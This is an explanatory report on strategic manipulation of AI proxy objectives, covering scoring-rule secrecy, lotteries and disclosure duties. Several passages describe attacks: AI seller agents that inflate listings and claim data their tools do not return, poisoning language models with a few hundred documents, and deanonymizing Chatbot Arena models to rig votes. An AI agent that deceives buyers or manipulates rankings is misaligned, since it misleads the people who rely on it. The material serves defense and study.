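# Defenses against outsiders who manipulate an AI system's proxy objective

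## The proxy, the parties who manipulate it, and a model of the contest

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that an AI system optimizes or ranks by because its designer cannot directly measure what matters. Search engine operators want useful pages at the top, but they cannot measure usefulness directly, so they score text, links and metadata. Lenders score payment histories, and marketplaces score reviews. Publishers, loan applicants and sellers have a stake in the outcome, and many of them can change the signals (the inputs the system observes) without changing the quality that the signals stand for. Web publishers have done this to search engines for years and call it search engine optimization. Designers have responded with secret formulas, audits, reputation scores and a good deal of theory from economics and machine learning.

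AI shopping assistants are a recent case. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where an AI model looked at a page of eight products and bought one. They ran 200 trials to see how often the model picked each item. Then they asked a second model, working for one of the sellers, to rewrite that seller's product description, with instructions not to invent features, and repeated the trials with the product, price and ratings unchanged. The product's share of purchases rose on average by 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 did the buying, 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 points with GPT-4.1. The rewrite made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of the pairings of product category and buying model, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points.

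The assistant's designer wants the customer to end up with a good product, but the assistant relies on a proxy, which is how good the product looks from its listing. The seller wants sales, and would presumably be just as happy to get them by improving the product if that cost no more than rewording the listing. Here, the designer is whoever builds or runs the system and picks its scoring rule (the function that turns signals into a decision, score or rank). A participant is any outside party whose data, content or reports the system scores.

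One seller with better copy does limited harm. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when every seller tries to improve its copy. They took ten real data tools for Amazon from a software marketplace and ran each one beforehand to find out which of 360 questions it could answer. AI agents then wrote the tools' descriptions over many rounds, instructed only to get selected more often, and other AI agents chose tools from the descriptions alone. With four of the five models that played the sellers, sellers made bigger claims but buyers kept choosing capable tools. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied one another's wording and listed data their tools did not return. The buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from picking at random. One tool that won customers this way, a database of seller contacts, could answer none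 of the questions. Outside the laboratory, Semafor's *AI is the latest gatekeeper between brands and buyers* (2026) reported that some companies now generate large amounts of positive content, hoping to rank higher in AI answers.

### Goodhart's law and its adversarial form

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers lean on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularized a shorter wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That covers several different mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four of them:

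- Regressional: every imperfect proxy contains some error, so picking the top scorers also picks those whose error happened to be favorable.
- Extremal: hard selection leads into a range of scores where the old relationship between proxy and goal never held.
- Causal: the designer's own intervention breaks the link. Someone who fills a valley with windmills on the strength of a wind-speed model changes the wind.
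- Adversarial: another party, with goals of its own, breaks the link.

When a designer changes the scoring rule, ordinary measurement error stays roughly the same, but the error that participants create changes, because they have more reason to fake a signal that counts for more. The designer therefore cannot estimate adversarial error once from old data and correct for it.

Manheim and Garrabrant further divide the adversarial variant into adversarial misalignment and cobra effects. In adversarial misalignment, an outsider who knows the designer's metric exploits it for private ends, though the designer offered no reward. In a cobra effect, the designer's own incentive causes the trouble. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Search rankings fall somewhere between the two. Search companies don't intend to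 reward keyword stuffing, but a high position is worth money, so it works much like a bounty.

### Manipulation and improvement

Participants sometimes respond to a scoring rule by improving rather than cheating. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) give the example of a software company that favors applicants with many open-source contributions. Applicants who hear of this contribute more, which gives the company better engineers if contributing builds skill, but not if good engineers merely happen to contribute more. Miller and his co-authors call a response gaming when it changes the prediction but not the true label, and improvement when it changes both for the better. They determine which one a rule encourages by comparing the average true label before and after people respond.

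Telling manipulation from improvement in practice requires knowing what causes what. Podimata's 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, describes models that sort features into causal ones, such as hours of study, and proxies, such as the number of credit cards a borrower holds. But Miller and colleagues show that a rule based only on a non-causal feature can still encourage improvement if the easiest way to raise that feature is to change a causal one. For example, an exam score does not make anyone competent, but people will study for the exam if cheating is hard enough. Miller and colleagues also prove that finding rules that reward improvement is in general as hard as working out the causal structure.

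Most of the theory of defense sets this problem aside. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) notes that the classical work assumes that changing one's features does not change the label, and it drops that assumption. This report likewise uses "manipulation" to mean changing a signal to gain a better score without improving the quality behind it. The shopping cases show that manipulation can be hard to separate from improvement. Rewriting a description does not improve the product, but it can tell buyers something true that the old description left out. In most of the markets where Tang and colleagues saw only mild inflation, buyers had a higher success rate at the end than at the start.

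### Live inputs, training data and feedback

A seller who edits a listing changes an input that a finished system is about to score, which security researchers call evasion. Other participants corrupt the data from which the system learns, which is called poisoning. According to the OECD, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks partly by the stage of the system's life at which they happen.

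Poisoning a system's training data and manipulating its inputs call for different defenses, because a poisoned system can go wrong on inputs that nobody has touched. Poisoning can also take little material. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that about 250 malicious documents compromised all of the models to a similar degree, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. This result gives little support to defenses that rely on the manipulator controlling only a tiny share of the data.

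A third way to manipulate a proxy is through feedback. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes an attack on LMArena, a public site that ranks AI models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The attacker finds the language in which a favored model does best against its rivals and submits prompts only in that language. This skews the ranking even if every vote is sincere. If developers later reuse those prompts to test new models, the tests will favor models similar to the one the attacker was promoting.

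The mathematics below fits live inputs best, since it assumes a participant who changes its own signal after the designer has fixed a rule.

### Strategic classification as a two-move game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the contest its standard form in machine learning. The designer, called Jury, moves first and publishes a classifier *f* that accepts or rejects. The participant, called Contestant, has true features *x*, sees *f*, and may present different features *x′* at a cost *c(x, x′)*. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. A Contestant whose true features would be rejected therefore changes them if some accepted *x′* costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that the classifier's verdict on the presented features matches the correct verdict on the true ones. This is a Stackelberg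 game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds.

In their opening example, a school learns from data that children from homes with many books do well, and applicants' parents then buy books nobody will read. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the school wants to admit exactly the families who own at least 101 books, and each extra book costs 0.05 on a scale where admission is worth 2. A family will then buy up to 39 books to get in. If the school publishes a threshold of 101, every family that started with at least 62 books gets in. If it publishes a threshold of 140, the families who get in are exactly those who started with at least 101.

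The threshold of 140 has zero strategic error, which is the error that remains once participants have responded, although it looks like a mistake on the old data, where it rejects every family with between 101 and 139 books. A rule chosen to keep strategic error small is called strategy-robust. Hardt and colleagues prove that a designer can learn nearly optimal rules of this kind efficiently when costs have a fairly simple structure, as they do with books, but that for general costs even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. The school in the example also knew exactly what a book costs and what admission is worth to a family, whereas real designers seldom know the equivalent figures.

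### A small numerical model

A model with only acceptance and rejection is too coarse for comparing defenses that raise or lower the weight given to a signal. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) uses a continuous score instead, and a simplified version of its model gives a short formula.

Let *η* be a participant's true quality, such as how relevant a website is to a query. The designer sees only a signal *x*, which equals *η* when nobody manipulates, and sets the decision

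*y* = *βx* + *β*₀.

The weight *β* is how strongly the decision responds to the signal, and *β*₀ is a constant.

Participants prefer a higher *y*. Inflating the signal by an amount *a* costs a participant *a*²/(2*mγ*), where *γ* is that participant's skill at manipulation and *m* is how easy the signal is for anyone to fake. A participant who believes the weight is *b* expects each further unit of inflation to add *b* to the score. The next unit costs *a*/(*mγ*), which grows with the amount already added. The participant stops where gain and cost are equal, at *a* = *mbγ*, and the designer receives

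*x* = *η* + *mbγ*.

Putting this into the decision rule gives the designer's error:

*y* − *η* = −(1 − *β*)*η* + *βmbγ* + *β*₀.

The designer refits the constant *β*₀ so that the error averages zero, which removes whatever inflation participants have in common. What remains is variation between them. Assume that quality has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with skill at manipulation. The two sources of error then simply add when one squares the error and takes the average, and with *k* standing for *m*² times the variance of *γ*, the loss is

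**Loss = (1 − *β*)² + *kβ*²*b*²**

The first term is the penalty for discounting a signal that carries real information. The second is noise from manipulation. People inflate the signal in proportion to the weight they believe it has, *b*, and this inflation affects the decision in proportion to the actual weight, *β*. The signal's manipulability, *k*, is the variance that manipulation adds when everyone believes the signal has full weight, divided by the true variance in quality.

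Frankel and Kartik assume that participants know the rule, so their *b* always equals *β* and the second term is *kβ*⁴. Keeping *b* separate extends their model to participants who guess the rule wrongly or have not yet noticed a change in it. They define *k* as a ratio of standard deviations, which is the square root of the *k* used here, so the two are equal when *k* is 1.

With *k* = 1 the formula gives these losses:

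| Rule | Actual weight *β* | Believed weight *b* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule, nobody manipulates | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Naive rule, everyone knows it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signal ignored | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half weight, nobody manipulates | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half weight, everyone knows it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

The naive rule uses the signal itself as the score. It is perfect on data from before anyone had a reason to manipulate the signal, but once everyone knows the rule, it does no better than giving every participant the same average score. Half of the signal's variance still comes from true quality at that point, but the rule treats the other half as quality too. For other values of *k*, the naive rule's loss under full knowledge is *k*, so if the signal is easy enough to fake, the designer would do better to ignore it. The best weight on the signal is between 0 and 1.

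Unequal skill at manipulation distorts the ranking. If every website inflated its signal by the same amount, the refitted constant would remove the inflation and the ranking would be right. The model assumes for simplicity that skill and quality are unrelated, but they could be correlated positively or negatively. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, while students with good test coaching may also have had better schooling.

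### Three costs

A defense can reduce accuracy when no one is manipulating the proxy. In the model, the loss at *b* = 0 measures this effect. It equals (1 − *β*)², which is 0.25 at half weight (*β* = 0.5). The loss at *b* = *β* measures how accurate the rule remains when participants know it and respond to it. Designers often report only one of these losses, but a rule can do very well on one and poorly on the other.

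The third cost falls on honest participants, and the loss formula omits it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures it for accept-or-reject rules as social burden, the average cost a qualified person would have to pay to be accepted. In the school example, a threshold of 101 costs nothing to the families the school wants, while the strategy-robust threshold of 140 makes a family with 101 books buy 39 more it has no use for. Milli and colleagues prove that, under fairly broad assumptions about costs, any rule that is more accurate than the naive one after gaming also imposes a higher social burden. That burden can weigh more heavily on groups already at a disadvantage.

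Their result concerns designers who defend themselves by raising the threshold. Lowering the weight on a signal has the opposite effect in the linear model, where a participant spends *mb*²*γ*/2 on manipulation, so halving a known weight cuts the spending to a quarter. Participants who don't manipulate still lose out, because the refitted constant subtracts the average inflation from every score. An honest website of average quality therefore ranks below average.

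## Keeping the scoring rule secret

Participants can only target what they know about, so the easiest defense is to tell them little. A designer can hide which signals count, how much each one counts, or what the threshold for acceptance is. The designer can also publish the whole rule and hide whose item is being judged, as organizers of blind tastings do. Credit bureaus and search engines have mostly hidden signals and weights. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, hides from voters which models wrote the answers they compare.

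In the recurring model, secrecy lowers the believed weight *b* and leaves the actual weight *β* alone. With *β* = 1 and *k* = 1, the loss formula shrinks to

**Loss = *b*²**

If participants believe the signal has no weight, nobody inflates it and the loss is 0. The loss is 0.06 at a believed weight of 0.25, 0.25 at 0.5, 0.56 at 0.75, and 1 once participants know the true weight. Vague rumors about the weight therefore do little damage, and three quarters of the loss comes as the believed weight rises from 0.5 to its true value. Halving the weight and publishing it gives a loss of 0.31, so keeping the full weight secret does better as long as participants believe it is below about 0.56. Unlike halving the weight, keeping it secret doesn't reduce accuracy when nobody manipulates the signal.

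But participants can guess too high. If they all believe the weight is 1.2, the loss is 1.44, and the designer would have done better to publish the rule. Secrecy can also create noise by letting participants' guesses differ. Suppose that everyone is equally skilled at manipulation, with *m* and *γ* both equal to 1. Under a published rule, everyone adds 1 to the signal, the refitted constant removes it, and the loss is 0. Under a secret rule, if a random half of participants believe the weight is 0 and the rest believe it is 1, only the second half inflate the signal, and the loss is 0.25.

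### How outsiders learn the rule

Participants who can see their own scores can work out a simple rule in very few tries. If the score is linear in one signal, a participant can submit an item, raise the signal by one unit, and submit again. The change in score is the signal's weight. Participants who see only acceptance or rejection can find a threshold by halving the range with each try, which takes about ten tries for a whole-number cutoff between 0 and 1,000. Designers can slow this down by limiting the number of tries or showing only a rank, but participants can pool their results.

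Credit scoring shows what people can learn about a secret rule by pooling their results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair et al., 2021) cites the mass of online advice on raising secret credit scores and a public effort to reverse-engineer the score of SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. In that project, OpenSCHUFA, two campaign groups asked people in 2018 to donate copies of their credit reports. Journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analyzed more than 2,000 of the reports and found that some people with no negative entries still scored poorly. They did not recover the formula, and the donors were not a representative sample.

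Leaks can reveal more about a scoring rule. In May 2024 the search consultants Rand Fishkin and Mike King published analyses of about 2,500 pages of internal Google documentation found in a public code repository. The pages listed more than 14,000 attributes, including a site-wide authority measure and click data whose role Google's representatives had publicly played down. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine and warned against reading them out of context. The documents gave no weights and did not establish which attributes the live ranking used, so publishers could learn which attributes might be worth faking but not how much each would affect their ranking.

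In March 2023, X, then still called Twitter, published much of its recommendation code, with notes listing the weight of each predicted reaction in a post's score: 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, and −369 for a report of abuse. These weights apply to probabilities that a trained model predicts, and the company withheld that model, its training data, and code it uses against manipulation. Readers could therefore tell which reactions to seek, but not which posts the model would rate as likely to get them.

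### The price of opacity

Hardt and colleagues built their theory of strategic classification on public rules partly because they expected secret rules to become known. Ghalme and colleagues study what happens when participants have only partial knowledge of the rule. They imagine a designer who trains a strategy-robust rule on the assumption that participants will know it, but then keeps it secret. They define the "price of opacity" as the rule's strategic error when it is secret minus its strategic error when it is public. A positive price means that secrecy increases the error, so the designer should publish the rule.

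In the earlier school example, the school sets its threshold at 140 books to admit families who start with at least 101, since each will buy up to 39 more. Suppose the school hides the threshold and families guess 138. The guess and the real rule give different results only for families who own 138 or 139 books, which Ghalme and colleagues call the disagreement set. There may be almost no such families. But the two-book error excludes every qualified family that starts below 140, because those with 101 to 137 books buy only enough to reach 138, and those with 138 or 139 buy none because they think they already qualify.

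The families with 101 to 139 books form the enlargement set, meaning those whose final verdict depends on whether they respond to the real rule or to their guess. The set is large because families buy only as many books as they think they need, so they end up exactly at the guessed threshold. A guess that is too high does less harm. If families believe the threshold is 142, only those with 101 or 102 books give up and lose a place they could have had, though some others buy two books too many.

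Ghalme and colleagues prove that the published rule would accept everyone in the enlargement set and that the secret rule rejects them all. Secrecy can still help if enough of these people deserve rejection. But the published rule was already wrongly accepting those who do, so their share of the population cannot exceed that rule's strategic error. The price of opacity must therefore be positive whenever the enlargement set's share of the population is more than twice that error. A good robust rule makes few errors, so keeping it secret can correct only a few mistakes but can spoil many correct decisions.

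One experiment measured how much accuracy is lost by keeping the rule secret, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site. The classifier predicted whether a request had a credit grade of B or better from six features that borrowers can change, such as card utilization and the number of credit inquiries. Each simulated applicant trained a classifier on some number of other applicants' features and outcomes, then adjusted its own features accordingly. With a published rule, a classifier designed to withstand manipulation roughly matched the 84% accuracy of an ordinary one on unmanipulated data. With a secret rule, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower when applicants had few examples, and still about 4 points lower when they had 4,096 each.

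Much of this harm fell on qualified applicants. When applicants had few examples to learn from, the secret rule wrongly refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved if they had known the rule. Ghalme and colleagues then used the site's social network and let applicants learn only from friends and friends of friends. One woman in their illustrations would have been approved on her true features, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she concluded that she had to change something. She was refused because of the change. Another had few contacts, overestimated what approval would take, and did not try. An applicant with many contacts, some approved and some refused, guessed the rule well and did not change her features.

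The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that secrecy helps the designer. Ghalme and colleagues found this in a population drawn from two overlapping bell curves, where the advantage of secrecy persisted even as participants' guesses improved. They also note that a designer who hides a naive rule can sometimes beat the best public rule. If the school hid a threshold of 101 and families had no idea that books counted, nobody would buy any and the school would admit exactly the right families. The price of opacity is therefore mostly a concern for designers who have already raised the threshold in expectation of manipulation. They could in principle tailor the rule to participants' actual guesses, but designers who hide their rules seldom know those guesses.

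### When the rule keeps changing

Many designers revise their rules, and participants may know only the earlier versions, as when universities publish last year's cutoff scores. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model this situation as a sequence of rounds. In each round, the designer picks a rule, one participant arrives and changes their features to suit a weighted average of past rules, and the designer learns whether it judged them correctly. Each rule gets *γ* times the weight of the one that followed it, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. As *γ* rises from near 0 to near 1, participants go from considering only the latest past rule to weighing the whole history about equally.

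Shao and colleagues measure the designer's performance by its mistake bound, the most mistakes it can make while learning the right rule. Hiding the current rule can raise this bound by a factor of 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 when *γ* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Participants keep aiming at outdated rules, so even after the designer finds the right one, it keeps misjudging them until the old rules fade from the average, which takes on the order of 1/(1 − *γ*) rounds.

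The bound can also grow with the in-degree of the manipulation graph. This graph has a point for every possible set of features, and an arrow wherever a participant can turn one set into another. A point's in-degree is the number of arrows that lead to it, and so the number of different true profiles that could lie behind the same presented one. Under a public rule, participants who cannot get accepted have no reason to change their features, so when the designer wrongly rejects someone, it sees that person's true features and can learn from the mistake. Participants who work from an outdated guess about the rule may change their features and still be rejected. If twenty profiles could have led to the one the designer sees, it does not know which of them it should have accepted.

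Shao and colleagues show that the in-degree factor also appears under a public rule if participants who are bound to fail sometimes change their features anyway. They prove that each factor is unavoidable in some settings, but not that both must apply in full at the same time. Their proofs also assume that one of the candidate rules makes no mistakes, that the designer's learning method uses no randomness, and that participants arrive in the worst order for the designer. In this setting, a designer who used the perfect rule from the first round would make no mistakes, with or without secrecy. The extra mistakes arise because the designer and the participants are learning at the same time, so these mistakes should most affect new systems and those that change often.

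### Telling participants part of the rule

A designer can also publish partial information about the rule. Employers name the topics of an interview but not the questions, and lenders may list factors they ignore. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, treat this as an announcement that the real rule belongs to a certain set of rules. The announcement must be true, and participants combine it with what they already believed.

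In one of their examples, test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only people who score at least 1.9 are qualified. Raising a score by some amount costs that same amount, and acceptance is worth 1. The best public threshold is 2. Everyone who starts above 1 then moves up to 2, including the 45% of the population who start between 1 and 1.9 and are not qualified, so accuracy is only 55%. Suppose the designer still uses 2 but says only that the threshold is either 1.8 or 2, and participants think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8. Scoring 2 instead of 1.8 then raises their perceived chance of acceptance by only 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.1. The extra rise costs unqualified people more than that, so they stop at 1.8 or stay where they are. It costs people who start at 1.9 or above at most 0.1, so they move up to 2, and accuracy is 100%.

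The trick relies on participants assigning 90% probability to the wrong threshold, which they would presumably revise after seeing a few rounds of results. It also leaves many unqualified people spending resources on a rise that gets them nothing.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a more general result in the same paper. For rules that set a threshold on a single score, full secrecy never lets in more unqualified people than full disclosure does, and full disclosure turns away the fewest qualified ones. This fits the finding about loans, where the only harm was extra rejections. It also suggests that secrecy makes sense for a search engine, which can leave out some good pages when it has thousands of relevant ones for ten places, so long as it keeps out spam. Secrecy is harder to justify for an office that decides on welfare benefits, because wrongful refusals are more serious there.

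*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) makes no assumptions about what participants believe. The designer publishes a set of possible rules and privately picks one. Unlike in a random draw, participants don't know the odds of each rule being picked. They are cautious and manipulate only if the result would pass every rule in the set. On artificial data built to show the effect, the best single public rule reached 88.4% accuracy, a set of two rules reached 94.5%, and a set of three reached 99.2%.

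They also tested the approach by predicting employment from American census data, again with simulated participant responses. Accuracy rose as the designer was allowed more vagueness, then leveled off well before the designer had used all of it. Vagueness helped only when the designer trained the rule and the published set together. When the designer trained a rule for full disclosure and blurred it afterwards, accuracy soon fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Ghalme and colleagues describe much the same mistake. Real participants may be less cautious than these simulated ones, and many will act on a guess if they think one rule in the set is more likely than the rest.

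### Hidden identities on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings by a published method, so its defense depends on keeping the answers anonymous. Researchers at Google, UC Berkeley and other institutions tested that anonymity in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). Asking a model who it was identified it more than 90% of the time, but the site already discards votes when a model names itself. So the researchers collected 50 answers per model to each of many fixed prompts and trained simple classifiers on word counts. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers identified a target model's answers with over 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models tested.

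An attacker who can recognize a model can vote for it every time it appears. In simulations on past votes, moving a leading model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes, and lifting one from fifth to first took 3,127. Casting those 3,127 votes would have taken about 206,000 conversations, because the site picks the models and the target seldom comes up. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method that also uses votes between other models. The site fits all ratings jointly, so those votes shift the target's position slightly too. An attacker who identified every model and rigged every vote could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of votes.

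These were simulations, and in January 2025 the site's operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking. According to *Leaderboard Hacking*, the number of manipulated votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes on the board, and the main text leaderboard now has more than 5 million. But methods for identifying models from their responses have kept improving. *InterPol* (2026) describes a newer one and finds that an attacker who votes against higher-ranked rivals as well as for the target needs 22,200 conversations to move it from fifth to first, about half as many as with votes for the target alone. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) reports that image generators also leave recognizable traces.

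Cryptographers design for this under Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even when an opponent knows everything about it except a key. A leaked key is easy to replace, but a model's writing style is not. The site's operators have therefore turned to making each vote more expensive. The Google and Berkeley team estimated that the attack would cost about $440 without any defenses, nearly all of it for training the classifier. Logins and limits on votes per account force an attacker to obtain many accounts. Discounting repeated prompts would force the attacker to train a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 per classifier.

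Researchers have also tested keeping a voting leaderboard's exact ranking secret. An attacker can avoid suspicion by using the public ranking to predict how most people vote, then voting the same way whenever its target is absent. If the site publishes a slightly falsified ranking instead, attackers who follow it become easier to detect. Adding more noise exposes more attackers but makes the leaderboard less accurate for honest readers.

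### Duties to disclose

The law sometimes limits how much designers can keep secret. The European Union's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 requires online marketplaces and search engines to describe the main parameters that determine ranking and explain their relative importance. They do not have to disclose their algorithms, or any information that would with reasonable certainty enable someone to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a wider simplification of digital law. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 also requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some matter more than others.

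A platform that follows these rules tells participants which signals matter most, but it doesn't have to give numerical weights. In the recurring model, this moves *b* toward *β* but doesn't make them equal. The effect on accuracy depends on what participants believed before and on whether the designer trained its rule with the disclosure in mind. A field experiment in Kenya directly measured the loss from full disclosure. Hikri and Rosenfeld's results lend some support to the European approach, because they suggest that the law should limit how vague a designer can be while leaving some discretion within that limit.

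The German credit bureau SCHUFA has moved toward openness by announcing a new score built from twelve criteria, with points that consumers can look up and add together themselves. Several of the criteria, such as the age of a person's oldest bank account, are hard to change at short notice, so publishing them helps manipulators less than publishing the weight a search engine gives to a link or a keyword.

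## Adding randomness to decisions and rankings

A designer can publish everything about a rule and still leave each outcome uncertain by using a lottery. The designer announces several rules and the odds of each, then draws one separately for each participant after that participant submits, so the result can't leak beforehand. A secret rule, by contrast, treats everyone the same way, so participants who infer it can tailor their submissions to it precisely.

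### A lottery over cutoffs

Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those at 6 or above are qualified. Raising a score by one point takes time or money worth 0.2, where acceptance is worth 1, so nobody will raise their score by more than five points. If the designer publishes a cutoff of 6, everyone who starts above 1 gets in. That includes the unqualified applicants between 1 and 6, who are half of the total, so the error rate is 50%. The most accurate fixed cutoff is 10, the top of the scale. Everyone who starts above 5 then moves up to 10, and the only mistakes are the 10% of applicants who start between 5 and 6. But qualified applicants spend 0.4 on average raising their scores, which reveals nothing new about them.

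Now suppose the designer draws each applicant's cutoff at random from a range of about 3.5 to 8.5. Each extra point within that range raises the chance of acceptance by just under 0.2, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Gaining a point costs 0.2, slightly more than it is worth, so no applicant tries to raise their score. The error is about 12.5% and comes from applicants near the middle of the range. Someone with a score of 5 is accepted 30% of the time, and someone with a score of 7 is rejected 30% of the time.

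A different lottery is more accurate. The chance of acceptance rises from 0 at a score of 5 to 20% at 6, stays at 20% until just below 10, and is 100% at 10. An unqualified applicant at 5.5 already has a 10% chance, so moving to 10 would add 90 percentage points at a cost of 0.9, for no net gain. Moving to 10 is worthwhile for a qualified applicant at 7, because it adds 80 percentage points at a cost of 0.6. All the qualified applicants get in, along with a few unqualified ones between 5 and 6, and the error is only 1%.

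| Rule | Error if nobody moves | Error once applicants respond | Average cost to the qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 6 | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Cutoff at 10 | 40% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Random cutoff from 3.5 to 8.5 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 20% chance below 10, certainty at 10 | 33% | 1% | 0.4 |

The random cutoff is the only rule here whose error stays the same whether or not applicants know about it. However, it makes mistakes even when nobody would have cheated.

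Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, judge a rule by its efficiency, which is its accuracy minus the cost to qualified people of moving. In the example, the cutoff at 10 has an accuracy of 0.9 and costs the qualified 40% of applicants 0.4 each, so its efficiency is 0.74. The random cutoff has an efficiency of 0.875. Braverman and Garg prove that, when moving down is free and a roundabout move never costs less than a direct one, there is always a rule that achieves the highest possible efficiency and gives nobody a reason to move.

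The proof starts from any rule and calculates each applicant's net gain under it, which is the chance of acceptance minus the money spent. The designer then writes a new rule that accepts each applicant who stays put with a probability equal to that net gain. Under the cutoff at 10, an applicant at 8 pays 0.4 for certain acceptance, so the new rule gives that applicant a 60% chance for free. Qualified applicants lose some chance of acceptance but save the same amount in costs, which leaves efficiency unchanged. Unqualified applicants are accepted less often, which raises efficiency from 0.74 to 0.83 in this example. Adjusting the odds further gives the random cutoff's 0.875, the highest possible here.

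The theorem concerns efficiency, which includes both accuracy and applicants' costs, and it fails if the designer gives those costs less weight than accuracy. The lottery with a 1% error has an efficiency of 0.83, but a designer who gave applicants' costs half as much weight as accuracy would prefer it. The gain in accuracy also depends on the scale ending at 10. If scores could go higher, a fixed cutoff of 11 would make no mistakes, though it would raise qualified applicants' costs even further.

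### Sticking to the lottery

Once applicants have submitted honest scores, the designer can see who is qualified. Ignoring the lottery and accepting everyone at 6 or above would then cut the error from 12.5% to 0. Applicants who expect this will raise their scores, and the defense fails. Braverman and Garg prove that the designer has this incentive to deviate under every lottery that is more accurate than the best fixed rule. The designer therefore needs a way to commit to the lottery, such as a draw that outsiders can check.

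The law may also require that applicants with identical records get identical outcomes, and a lottery would break that rule. Separate lotteries at several schools also raise an applicant's overall chance of admission. If an applicant with a score of 6 has a 50% chance at each of three schools that draw independently, the chance of getting into at least one is 87.5%. To correct for this, the schools would have to coordinate their odds, and each has little reason to do so.

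A single designer has the same problem if applicants can try again. Someone with a score of 4.5 has a 20% chance of succeeding on each draw and an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten draws. The designer can reuse each applicant's first draw, but this works only if applicants can't easily return under new names.

Braverman and Garg suggest noisy signals as a substitute for a lottery. In their example, half the population is unqualified but can pass as qualified at a cost of 0.5. If the signal is perfectly precise, every unqualified person does so, and no fixed rule gets more than 50% of cases right. If the signal is noisy, so that an unqualified person looks qualified half the time without doing anything, paying 0.5 would only raise that person's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%. That brings no net gain, so nobody pays, and a fixed rule that accepts everyone who looks qualified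 is right 75% of the time.

The designer can't later remove this kind of randomness, because it never sees the precise signal. A regulator could create it by limiting the information an institution receives. Noise can also help a minority group that finds manipulation harder or easier than the majority does. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, a single cutoff chosen for overall accuracy is less accurate for the minority in both cases. With enough noise, neither group manipulates and the rule is equally accurate for both. In some cases overall accuracy rises too, but noise that doesn't deter anyone only makes the signal less accurate.

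### When a mixture beats the best fixed rule

These examples use a single score, but most AI systems use many signals. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) proves that, with any number of signals, the best lottery is strictly more accurate than the best fixed rule if two conditions hold. First, the best fixed rule must still make some mistakes after participants respond. Second, there must be at least two equally good fixed rules that participants cannot game with the same response. For example, a lender might have one rule that relies on card balances and another that relies on the age of accounts. An applicant who changes only one of these can game only one rule, and changing both is harder.

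The proof uses a 50/50 lottery between two such rules. Participants' response can be the best one to at most one of the rules. They game the other less effectively than they could, so it makes fewer mistakes than it would if the designer had used it alone. The average of the two error rates is therefore lower than the error rate of either rule used alone.

This argument assumes that a rule makes the most errors when participants respond to it as well as they can. That is reasonable for a spam filter, where legitimate senders pass without effort. The assumption is false for the cutoff at 10, which misjudges 10% of applicants when they respond well and 40% when they do nothing, because even qualified applicants have to adjust to pass. When honest participants have to adjust, a 50/50 mixture could confuse them and increase the error.

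In any case, the best lottery is at least as accurate as the best fixed rule, because a fixed rule is itself a lottery that gives one rule all the probability. But a badly chosen lottery can easily be less accurate. Geary and Gouk also prove that a designer can learn a good lottery from data at the same rate as a good fixed rule.

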